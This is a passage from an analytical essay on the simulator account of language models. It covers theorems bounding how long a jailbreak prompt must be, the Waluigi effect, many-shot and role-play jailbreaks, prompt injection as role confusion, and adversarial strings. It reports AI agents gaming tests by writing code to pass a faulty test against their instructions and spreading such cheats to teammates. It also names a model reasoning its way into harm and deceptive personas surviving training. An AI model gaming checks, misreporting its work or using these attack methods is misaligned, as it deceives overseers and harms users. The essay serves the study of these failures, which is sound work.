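At the length in the theorem, this difference is smaller than ε.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 for Meta's Llama models, so the ill-behaved component starts with a weight between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the last two terms add up to 3.7. The most favourable values for an attacker give (18 + 3.7)/20 ≈ 1.1 sentences, and the least favourable give (30 + 3.7)/5 ≈ 6.7. So a prompt of about one to seven sentences would be enough.

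These lengths are so short because β is large. At β = 5, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, and at β = 20, by nearly 500 million. The bound depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm, so if developers made the ill-behaved component a million times rarer, the bound would grow by 2.8 sentences at β = 5 and by 0.7 at β = 20.

The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, so it doesn't guarantee a long harmful answer. It also doesn't guarantee behavior worse than γ. If the ill-behaved component is only slightly rude, the prompt will make the model only slightly rude.

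### Preset instructions, conversations and repeated draws

Theorem 2 covers models with a system prompt, assuming that its instructions, s₀, are typical of the well-behaved component. Each sentence of s₀ is then evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh it. If β′ is the most that such a sentence counts on average, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, the sufficient length grows by

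(β′/β) · |s₀| + (σ/β) · √(|s₀|/δ) + 1

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the instructions. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. With those values and δ = 10%, ten sentences of instructions add about 15 + 3.5 + 1, or roughly 20 sentences. On this theory, longer instructions protect a model better than a lower α does, because their effect grows in proportion to their length. But these are upper bounds on what an attacker needs, and the true cost could be much lower.

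Theorem 3 concerns conversations, where the model's replies become part of the context. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component, so one refusal makes the next more likely. The amount of hostile text sufficient to shift the model therefore grows with the total length of its replies. This makes gradual steering look inefficient compared with a single long prompt. However, the bound assumes that the replies come from the well-behaved component. If the model concedes a small point, its reply becomes evidence for the badly behaved component instead.

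A developer can also draw n replies and keep the one with the best score. If a prompt has raised the probability of an ill-behaved reply to q, all n replies are ill-behaved with probability qⁿ. With ten draws, that probability is 0.1% for a weak prompt that raises q to 50%, but 99% for a strong one that raises it to 99.9%. Theorem 4 shows that the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences to offset the extra draws, which is less than half a sentence for ten draws at β = 5. The theorem doesn't cover a filter outside the model that can reject every reply.

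### The experiment with Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used it as P₋, with the ordinary chat model as P₊. The estimates of 20, 30 and 50 come from this pair.

They then gave the chat model progressively longer disagreeable text and measured how far its predictions differed from those of the disagreeable copy. In the theory, this difference starts near log 1/α, falls by about β with each sentence, and then levels off at zero. The measured difference fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences. The fitted line gave (log 1/α)/β ≈ 3, the number of sentences at which the two components should be about equally probable. The model's replies became disagreeable at about that length, and its default safety instructions delayed the change by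 about one sentence.

The shape of the curve supports the theory, but the estimates of β don't agree well. If log 1/α is between 18 and 30, a ratio of 3 implies a β between 6 and 10, well below the 20 measured with the stand-ins. The two behaviours tested, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, are also much milder than the ones developers work hardest to prevent.

Formatting also made a large difference. The chat model resisted the disagreeable statements well enough for Wolf and colleagues to use it as the well-behaved component when the statements were separated in one way, but not when they were separated in another. The theory can describe this only by giving the same statements a different β in each format, and it can't predict which format will have the higher β.

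### Does training make bad behaviour easier to single out?

When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, β was about five times smaller than in the chat model. They conjecture that training against a behaviour lowers α and raises β, which makes the behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right text.

Training could make a model behave better in ordinary use but also make it easier to attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before training α is 1% and β is 2. With ε = 0.1, the sufficient length is (4.6 + 3.7)/2 ≈ 4.1 sentences. If training makes the ill-behaved component a million times rarer but raises β to 10, the length falls to (18.4 + 3.7)/10 ≈ 2.2 sentences.

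The evidence for the conjecture is limited. It comes from two behaviours in one family of models, and the base model and the chat model received differently formatted text. Since format alone could determine whether the prompt shifted the chat model's behaviour, it may account for some of the difference in β.

A later test supports only the first half of the conjecture. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, 2024) fitted a formula with separate terms for a behaviour's prior probability and for how quickly examples in the prompt bring it out. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that post-training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make the model slower to learn it from examples. If that holds generally, an attacker needs more examples to manipulate a post-trained model, but each example is as effective as it would be on the base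 model.

Arora and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on only one. Light further training mostly changed the prior probabilities of the sources. Heavier training also damaged what the networks had learned about the other four, so training can do more than change the prior, at least in small networks. Larger networks needed more training before examples in the prompt stopped bringing back text from those four sources, so the amount required may grow with model size.

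### What the theorem assumes about the model

Any distribution can be split into two parts, one worse behaved than the other. Theorem 1 also requires the worse part to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the better part at every length. Wolf and colleagues say that, within their framework, their result applies to any behaviour a model shows with finite probability, but not every occasional lapse meets these conditions.

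If a model writes a rude sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, no prompt can make it ruder. If it contained an always-rude component with positive weight α, it would write n rude sentences in a row with a probability of at least α. The actual probability is 0.01ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive number, so the model has no such component. The theorem applies when lapses come in clusters, as they would if they came from a consistent character. Emergent misalignment suggests that some bad behaviour in real models is clustered in this way, but not that all of it is.

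Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the theorem holds even if each new sentence adds less evidence than the last, as long as the total grows without limit. If the total after n sentences is β√n instead of βn, the least favourable case above takes 6.7² ≈ 45 sentences instead of 6.7. But if the total levels off, a small enough α protects the model against prompts of any length.

Even if a suitable prompt exists, an attacker has to find it. Wolf and colleagues prove that such prompts are common among texts typical of the ill-behaved component. Under their estimates for Llama 2, at least 90% of those texts longer than five sentences would work. This helps only an attacker who knows what such texts look like. Their experiment suggests that an approximation can be good enough, but they had full access to the model and could train a copy of it. An attacker who can only send messages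 to a closed system has much less information, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the search would take.

A fixed mixture is also a doubtful description of a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose that after the prompt the ill-behaved component has probability q, and the model then writes some reasoning r. The reasoning becomes part of the context and changes the probability to q(r). But the model draws r from the same mixture, so on average nothing changes:

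E[q(r)] = q

For example, suppose q is 20%, and the ill-behaved component writes a revealing line in its reasoning half the time, while the well-behaved one never writes such a line. The line has a 10% chance of appearing, which would raise q to 100%. If it doesn't appear, q falls to about 11%. The expected value of q is still 20%.

In a fixed mixture, reasoning can reveal which component is producing the text but can't change how often the bad one produces it. If a model refuses more hostile requests when it reasons first, either the reasoning has changed the components themselves or the mixture is the wrong description. The same is true if a model reasons its way into doing harm, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when it argued that a real maintainer was fictional. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning to reach particular results, so we should expect reasoning to do more than reveal which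 character was chosen. Wolf and colleagues' experiments used models that predate this kind of training.

### The Waluigi effect

Wolf and colleagues cite an informal version of the argument, published shortly before the theorems, as an inspiration for their mixture. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) claimed that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite from it. Nardo named the effect after the mischievous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. The "luigi" is the well-behaved character and the "waluigi" is its opposite.

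Nardo gave three explanations. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum's ban on discussing pink elephants suggests that someone there wants to discuss them. Specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them afterwards takes very little more. And stories that introduce a hero usually later introduce a villain with opposite traits.

Unlike the theorems, these explanations give a reason to expect that training a model to behave well also makes the opposite behaviour easier to specify. This is close to the conjecture that training raises β. But the post offers no measurements of how easy the opposite behaviour was to produce before and after training, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't support the claim that it becomes easier.

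*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) separates two further claims in the post from the effect itself. One is that conversations tend to end with the waluigi. A single bad reply rules out a good character for the rest of the conversation, because a good character never acts badly, but polite replies never rule out a bad character, because it can pretend to be good. Nardo cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which sometimes turned hostile and, in the examples he had seen, never became friendly again.

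A reader showed with a small calculation that this asymmetry doesn't make the change inevitable. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so after ten As the waluigi's probability is 1/1025. As the text gets longer, the chance that a B has appeared approaches 50%. This is another case of the rule that a mixture's own output can't change its average probabilities.

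Other readers defended the claim by pointing out that a model cannot use text that has dropped out of its context window. If the window holds only the last ten replies, the waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025, so a B will appear eventually. If the waluigi writes only B from then on, the model stays in that state. Nardo accepted that the change was not inevitable, and noted that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

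The argument about forgetting matters little in practice when the window is long. With a window of 100 replies, the waluigi's probability would fall below one in 10³⁰. The argument matters more for a waluigi that writes B only 1% of the time. After 100 good replies, its probability falls only from 50% to 27%, so good behaviour in a long conversation is weak evidence against a character who rarely misbehaves.

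Nardo also claimed that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails to remove deceptive waluigis and may make chatbots worse. A deceptive character that behaves well whenever it is being scored does earn the same reward as a sincere one. But as a reader objected, equal rewards don't lead training to favour the deceptive character. In the formula for the post-training optimum, equal scores multiply both characters' probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. The deceptive character might therefore survive training, but the argument doesn't show why it would become more probable.

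The informal theory also lacks a rule for dividing a model into characters. Nardo admitted that the same distribution can be split in many ways, which would leave the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" without a way to choose the right one. Wolf and colleagues avoid part of this problem by stating conditions that their two components must meet, but someone testing a real model still has to find components that meet them.

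### How the effect grows with more examples

The best-known early evidence that the effects of examples accumulate came from *many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024. Attackers filled the long context windows of new models with dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The models became more likely to comply as the number of examples grew, and a power law fit the trend well.

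Bigelow and colleagues reproduced this pattern in their persona experiments on small models. They fitted the log-odds of the persona after N examples with

log-odds = b + k · N^(1−d)

where b reflects the persona's prior probability, k is the strength of the examples and d is how quickly further examples lose force. A constant β would mean d = 0, but the fitted d was above zero. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

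N* = (−b/k)^(1/(1−d))

The predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 across different strengths of the researchers' second intervention. A developer who could estimate these numbers for a dangerous behaviour would know roughly how many examples a model could withstand.

A good fit doesn't show that the model is doing Bayesian inference, because other curves fit nearly as well. When Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula and three rivals to the full curves of their small networks, the average errors were all about 0.027 to 0.028. The Bayesian formula did better at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law.

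The effect also depends on how the prompt presents harmful sentences, not only on how many it contains. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions, most of them unrelated. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as a series of example exchanges ending with an open slot for the next answer.

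The mixture can explain this if the evidence includes who is speaking. A good assistant and a bad one are about equally likely to receive a document full of bad advice, so the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) stays close to 1. Only a bad assistant is likely to have given the advice itself. But the speaker can't be the whole explanation. When the financial advice appeared as a log of the assistant's responses, with no request to continue it, only 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Asking the model to carry on in the same style raised this to 52%, and the figure for the financial documents from 0% to 68%. The model could have changed character, or it could have just followed an instruction to imitate bad advice. Several other leading models showed no difference between example exchanges and documents, so the effect doesn't hold for all models.

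### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI agents now often work in teams, where one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether a single bad example can spread this way. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

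When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To rule out that some teams had more tempting problems, Vaid also planted records and varied one feature at a time. The table shows how many agents cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats.

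| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. For GPT-4.1, it multiplied the odds of cheating by about 62, while the next two together multiplied them by only 2.6. After three cheats, the odds were about 16 to 1. They would have been more than 20,000 to 1 if the cheats had counted as independent and equally strong evidence. The effect of further cheats fell off much faster than a constant β allows. This drop would make sense if the second and third cheats mostly repeated what the agent had learned from the first.

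It is less clear what the agents learned. They may have taken the label as permission. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even without showing them an example. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reveal the real cause.

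The teammate's program in the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no program could pass honestly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, which is hard to explain by permission. But showing lone agents a working cheat with no source raised the number who cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60, so knowing the method doesn't explain everything either.

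On the simulator account, the record could instead be evidence that the agent is the sort of character who cheats. A change of character should also affect other tasks. When the same agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. However, the earlier permission and method were still in their context. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents and unlabelled records, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid tested only programming problems, so there is no evidence that these agents also became dishonest in other ways. Asking them unrelated questions, as Liu and colleagues did, would help distinguish a change of character from a local belief that this kind of cheating is allowed.

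Warnings from an honest teammate made agents less likely to cheat, as the odds calculation suggests. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. A warning had much less effect when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which implies only that some prompt would work, but a prompt that changes nearly every agent of one model may have no visible effect on another. Vaid mentions a different study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

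Both Luna and Opus 5.5 could reason before acting. Reasoning did little to protect Luna, and some of its agents used their reasoning to justify the cheat.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar behaviour outside these experiments, in a group of agents proving mathematical theorems. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found and reused the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, while about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained. The 14% cheating rate can't be compared directly with Vaid's 94%, because some of the agents never noticed the trick.

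Such cases also can't show how much one agent influences another, because nobody controls which agents see the bad example. In another 2026 incident, agents used a message board to share ways to exploit an evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Reading the board may then have given it a justification for something it was already doing.

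## Which attacks fit the simulator account and which do not

If a model continues whatever world and speaker its prompt suggests, an attack should work when it gives false evidence about either one, and text that gives no such evidence should have little effect. Role-play jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly fit this account, although current models resist them better than a simple simulator would. Meaningless strings don't fit, because they can work as attacks without giving such evidence. Refusals that persist when the prompt contains no Assistant don't fit either.

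### Role-play and persuasion against current models

A user who puts a harmful request in a story, or asks for a character without scruples, gives the model evidence that the text belongs to a different genre or comes from a different speaker. Shanahan and colleagues expected models to follow such cues because fiction already contains roles such as the rejected lover and the machine that attacks humans to protect itself.

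Fixed attacks of this kind still work on many open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten using known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 1.56% to 16.67% for requests about violent crime. Role-play and ready-made templates were among the most effective attacks.

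These averages combine opposite results from different models. In the three smaller models, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points, but Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models with up to 7,826 harmful requests per attack. In most of the attacks, an uncensored language model reworded the requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded.

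| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | no test |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | no test |
| Branching search over rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The figures for repeated rewording cover only some of the categories of harm. The table gives no separate rate for fiction because role-play appears in two rows. The fixed templates include well-known role-play prompts, and the persuasive rewordings include role-play alongside appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. The table's rates also can't be compared with those of Maple and colleagues, who point out that some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require real help with the harmful task.

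Newer models aren't always more resistant. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. But a stronger attacker should also have done much better at the branching search, which succeeded only slightly more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1% of prompts that drew any reply) than against Fable 5 (9.7%). Anthropic also found that the related model Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

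A bug-bounty firm's count suggests steadier progress. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from the firm's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the firm lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. A catalogue of known attacks mainly shows how well developers have dealt with those attacks and is less informative about new ones.

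### Whether resistance counts against the account

In the simplest version of the simulator account, a model will continue the text as any speaker the prompt describes convincingly. The low success rates against Claude models count against that version. They are compatible with the persona selection model, in which post-training makes one character so probable that a short prompt rarely displaces it, and with Behavior Expectation Bounds, which imply only that some prompt will work, not that a typical one will.

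A jailbreak's fame might also help a simulator resist it. Online text that quotes a well-known role-play template is often about attacks on chatbots, and a refusal may well follow the quotation. For a model trained on such text, the template is then evidence of an attack as well as of the character it describes. This could explain why three models did better on the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that such models may be refusing because they recognise the marks of a jailbreak, though they also list genuine robustness, misunderstood prompts and errors by the automated judges as possible causes.

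If this explanation is right and the model is reacting to the template, it should also refuse harmless requests in the same template and become vulnerable again when the wording is new. Franco's results give some support to the second prediction, since fixed templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8, while searches for new wordings worked 8.5% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair because a search can try several prompts for each request. Still, in the branching search against Fable 5.1, more than half of the successes came at the first step.

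Many of the successful rewordings don't seem to replace the Assistant. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where the persuasive rewordings and the search together succeeded 45.6% of the time. Franco describes its weak spots as topics where a plausible professional purpose helps, such as a researcher who studies coercion. A kind and honest assistant might well help a real researcher, so an attacker who gives false evidence about who is asking can deceive the Assistant without turning it into a different character. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how much the Assistant trusts unverified claims, which the simulator account leaves to the details of post-training.

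### What a role-play prompt changes inside a model

If role-play changes which character is answering, the network might still represent the request as harmful while writing a character who doesn't mind. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found something close to this in four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts used professional settings, such as academic threat analysis, rather than novels. These prompts cut refusal rates from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and the set of requests.

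The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Let r be the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with role-play. They measured how much of the original distinction remained by

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where a score near 1 means that it is about as strong as before, and a score near 0 means that little of it is left in that direction. In three models, when role-play had overcome a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request. Where the answer was about to begin, it was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the second score was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

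The models kept most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it was weak at the start of the answer, where it could affect what they wrote. This resembles the earlier experiments in which a model accurately represented where Alice lived or what Darwin got wrong but wrote something else. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back to the activations at the start of the answer, refusals rose to as much as 100%, though they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the difference.

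Two other results are harder to explain as a change of character. Adding a description of the character to the rest of the prompt raised harmful compliance by 12 percentage points on average, while adding the scenario to the closing instructions, with no character described, raised it by 38. The character was therefore a fairly small part of the effect. When the researchers edited the activations to undo the effect of the scenario, refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 34 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87 points in Gemma 2 9B. If the edit had restored a sensible character, the model should still have answered most of those requests. The edit may have acted on something closer to a general tendency to refuse.

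### Judging the speaker by style

A prompt injection gives the model false evidence about who is speaking. Markers in the input separate the user's words from the output of tools, such as a web browser, and from the model's own text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models identify the speaker by these markers or by how the text sounds.

In real conversations, the markers around a text nearly always match the text itself, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to detect either. The researchers instead trained the probes on ordinary web text, placing the same passages inside each of five kinds of marker: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. In four open models,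 they marked user-written text as tool output. If the markers had determined the result, the probes should have classified this text as tool text. The probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text.

The markers also made little difference to how the probe classified a model's reasoning. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the text of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were right, 83% when there were none, and 85% when they attributed everything to the user.

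These readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent, hiding the same command in web pages and varying only the text around it, which sometimes attributed the command to the user. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

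Another test used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. We would expect this if the model continues as though the Assistant had already decided.

Role confusion fits the account's prediction about the direction of the effect, because style really is evidence about a speaker. The size is wrong. Suppose that a sentence is 1,000 times as likely to come from a user as from a web page, and that the marker is wrong once in a million times. If both sources were equally likely at first, the odds that the sentence came from the user are

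1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000

A predictor that correctly accounted for the markers' reliability would rely on them when they conflict with style. The probes' percentages aren't the model's own probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to give style far too much weight. One likely reason is that markers and style rarely conflict in training, so the network has little chance to learn which matters more.

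There are also reasons to be careful with the probes. A web page can quote a person, so its text may sound like a user because a person wrote it. And *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that a related kind of probe, which detects injections in tool output, had partly learned the position and formatting of attacks. In applications they had trained on, these probes flagged a median of 80% of matching moments in conversations with no injection, and 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

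Ye and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training on identical text and keeping the command fixed. But the wording around the command could have made the attack more persuasive and, separately, raised the probe's reading. A stronger test would change the role recorded in the activations without changing the text, then check whether the model still follows the command.

### Resisting injections without knowing who is speaking

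Leading models now resist most standard injections. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of an Anthropic system card, attacks that adapted to the model's responses in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Smaller open models do much worse. The six that Kale and Vishwanath tested carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs.

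If style still misleads models about who is speaking, they must be resisting attacks in some other way. Ye and colleagues argue that models have memorised what attacks look like. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this by distinguishing a model that treats planted text as information from one that ignores it.

In one prompt injection test, a user asks for a list of the universities in a document where someone has planted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California", one that ignores it lists only the other universities, and one that understands that the question is part of the document includes Stanford in the list. Most prompt injection tests don't distinguish between the last two, because neither model has followed the planted instruction.

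Across 1,168 such cases, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided answering the planted question 85% of the time but took it into account only 68% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash avoided answering it only 63% of the time but took it into account 90% of the time. More reasoning made models less likely to obey the planted text, by an average of 12.6 percentage points at the highest setting, but did not make them better at using it as information.

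The planted questions were mostly harmless, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model would send someone's files to an attacker. They do show that a low attack success rate isn't evidence that a model has identified the speaker. A model with an accurate picture of the conversation would treat the question as part of the document and handle it as the user asked. Ignoring the question is sometimes sensible, as in a summary, but in a translation or an edit it leaves out part of the text.

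### Strings that mean nothing

The simulator account fails most clearly on non-semantic attacks, because it predicts that meaningless text should have little effect. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used automated search on open models to find strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. The strings look like random pieces of words, code and punctuation. Some also worked on closed models not used in the search.

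It is harder to say how well such strings work on the leading models of 2026, because Franco's tests did not include any. The encoded requests in those tests almost never worked, but they still have a meaning that the model can recover, so we can infer little from their failure about strings that have no meaning. Maple and colleagues note that attacks optimised against one model or family often transfer poorly to others. This would help protect closed models, whose internals an attacker can't use in a search, but not open-weight models, on which an attacker can run the search directly.

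### The intoxicated author

Marks and colleagues accept that these strings seem to conflict with the persona selection model. They doubt that the network models the Assistant as more likely to comply with a user who types gibberish. They reply that the string corrupts the network, so that it simulates the Assistant badly, much as getting a novelist drunk could change what a character in the novel does.

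They add a more specific explanation. The search in 2023 looked for strings that made the reply open in a compliant way. Once the reply has started to help, the most plausible continuation is that the Assistant goes on helping. If x is the request, g the string, o the compliant opening and y the rest of the answer, then

P(o, y | x, g) = P(o | x, g) · P(y | x, g, o)

The account explains the second factor well, because the opening is evidence about what the Assistant has decided. It does not explain the first factor, the effect of the string on the opening, beyond using the word "corrupts".

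The explanation of the second factor can be tested by leaving the string in place and replacing the opening of the model's answer with the first words of a refusal. If the string matters only through the opening, the model should go on refusing. Other kinds of jailbreak don't always need a compliant opening. Franco read a sample of the successful persuasive attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers began with a refusal, a criticism of the request or a claim to be educational, then supplied the harmful material. If searched strings can also produce harmful answers after such openings, the explanation is incomplete.

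If a jailbreak affects a model the way drink affects a novelist, the model should also get worse at other tasks, such as mathematics. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The strongest attack on the filters that developers place around their models caused almost no loss.

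This test is indirect because the study concerns jailbreaks in general. Complicated prompts might also lower performance without corrupting anything, just by giving the model more to process. But if strings found by search also leave strong models nearly as capable as before, intoxication is a poor description of their effect.

The analogy also fits poorly with the attack's precision. Alcohol makes a novelist's mistakes harder to predict, whereas the search finds a string that reliably produces the opening the attacker wanted. The analogy gives no way to predict which strings will work or on which models. Unless its defenders predict a general loss of skill, or that refusals will return when the opening changes, the reply protects the account from the evidence without adding a prediction.

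### The explanation from other neural networks

Networks that don't simulate people can also be manipulated through their inputs. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*. An image classifier has no Assistant to corrupt, so an explanation that covers both image classifiers and language models has an advantage over one that requires an author and a character.

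Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that the cause is the way networks add up many small effects. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values x. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, then the sum rises by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

If an image has 150,000 pixel values and the average weight is 0.01, changing each value by 0.01 raises the weighted sum by 15, although no single change is visible. Text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to it. But each token sets thousands of numbers in the activations, and the attacker can search for tokens whose effects add up in the desired direction. This attack exploits the trained network's particular weights, much as the chess opponent exploited a model's errors, but the tokens don't have to form meaningful text.

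Some evidence from language models supports this. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in activation space that controls refusal. Strings found by search suppressed that direction and drew attention away from the request in the parts of the network that contribute to the direction. An attack this specific wouldn't need to change the character or damage the rest of the model's writing, so the small loss of skill in Opus 4.6 is easier to explain this way than as intoxication.

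A defender of the simulator account can take a different lesson from image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so that a classifier saw, for example, a cat where people still saw a dog, and labelled the altered pictures as cats. A new classifier trained only on such pictures did well on ordinary pictures. So the changes contained patterns that help to identify cats, even though people can't see them. In the same way, a meaningless string might contain patterns that were real evidence about what came next in the training text.

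The claim that models condition on evidence would still hold if gibberish could be strong evidence for a situation nobody could name. But then knowing what a prompt means wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will respond.

### Refusals without an Assistant

A pure simulator should also continue a dangerous document when there is no chat and no assistant to refuse. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the plain list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. The likely next line of such a list is another instruction, so this behaviour doesn't fit a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful text outside the Assistant's turns.

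As with the coin toss, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, but the Assistant can disappear from a chat altogether. When a user sent only a programmer's placeholder for a prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, as if continuing a program. In 2023, researchers found that some chat models, when told to repeat a word many times, eventually produced text that resembled their training data. In both cases, the network went back to continuing a document.

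If some refusals remain in plain documents even when the character vanishes, they may come from something like a content filter rather than a character. Marks and colleagues cite research that compared models before and after post-training. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the internal features were new, but the new ones often concerned behaviour specific to chat models, including refusal.

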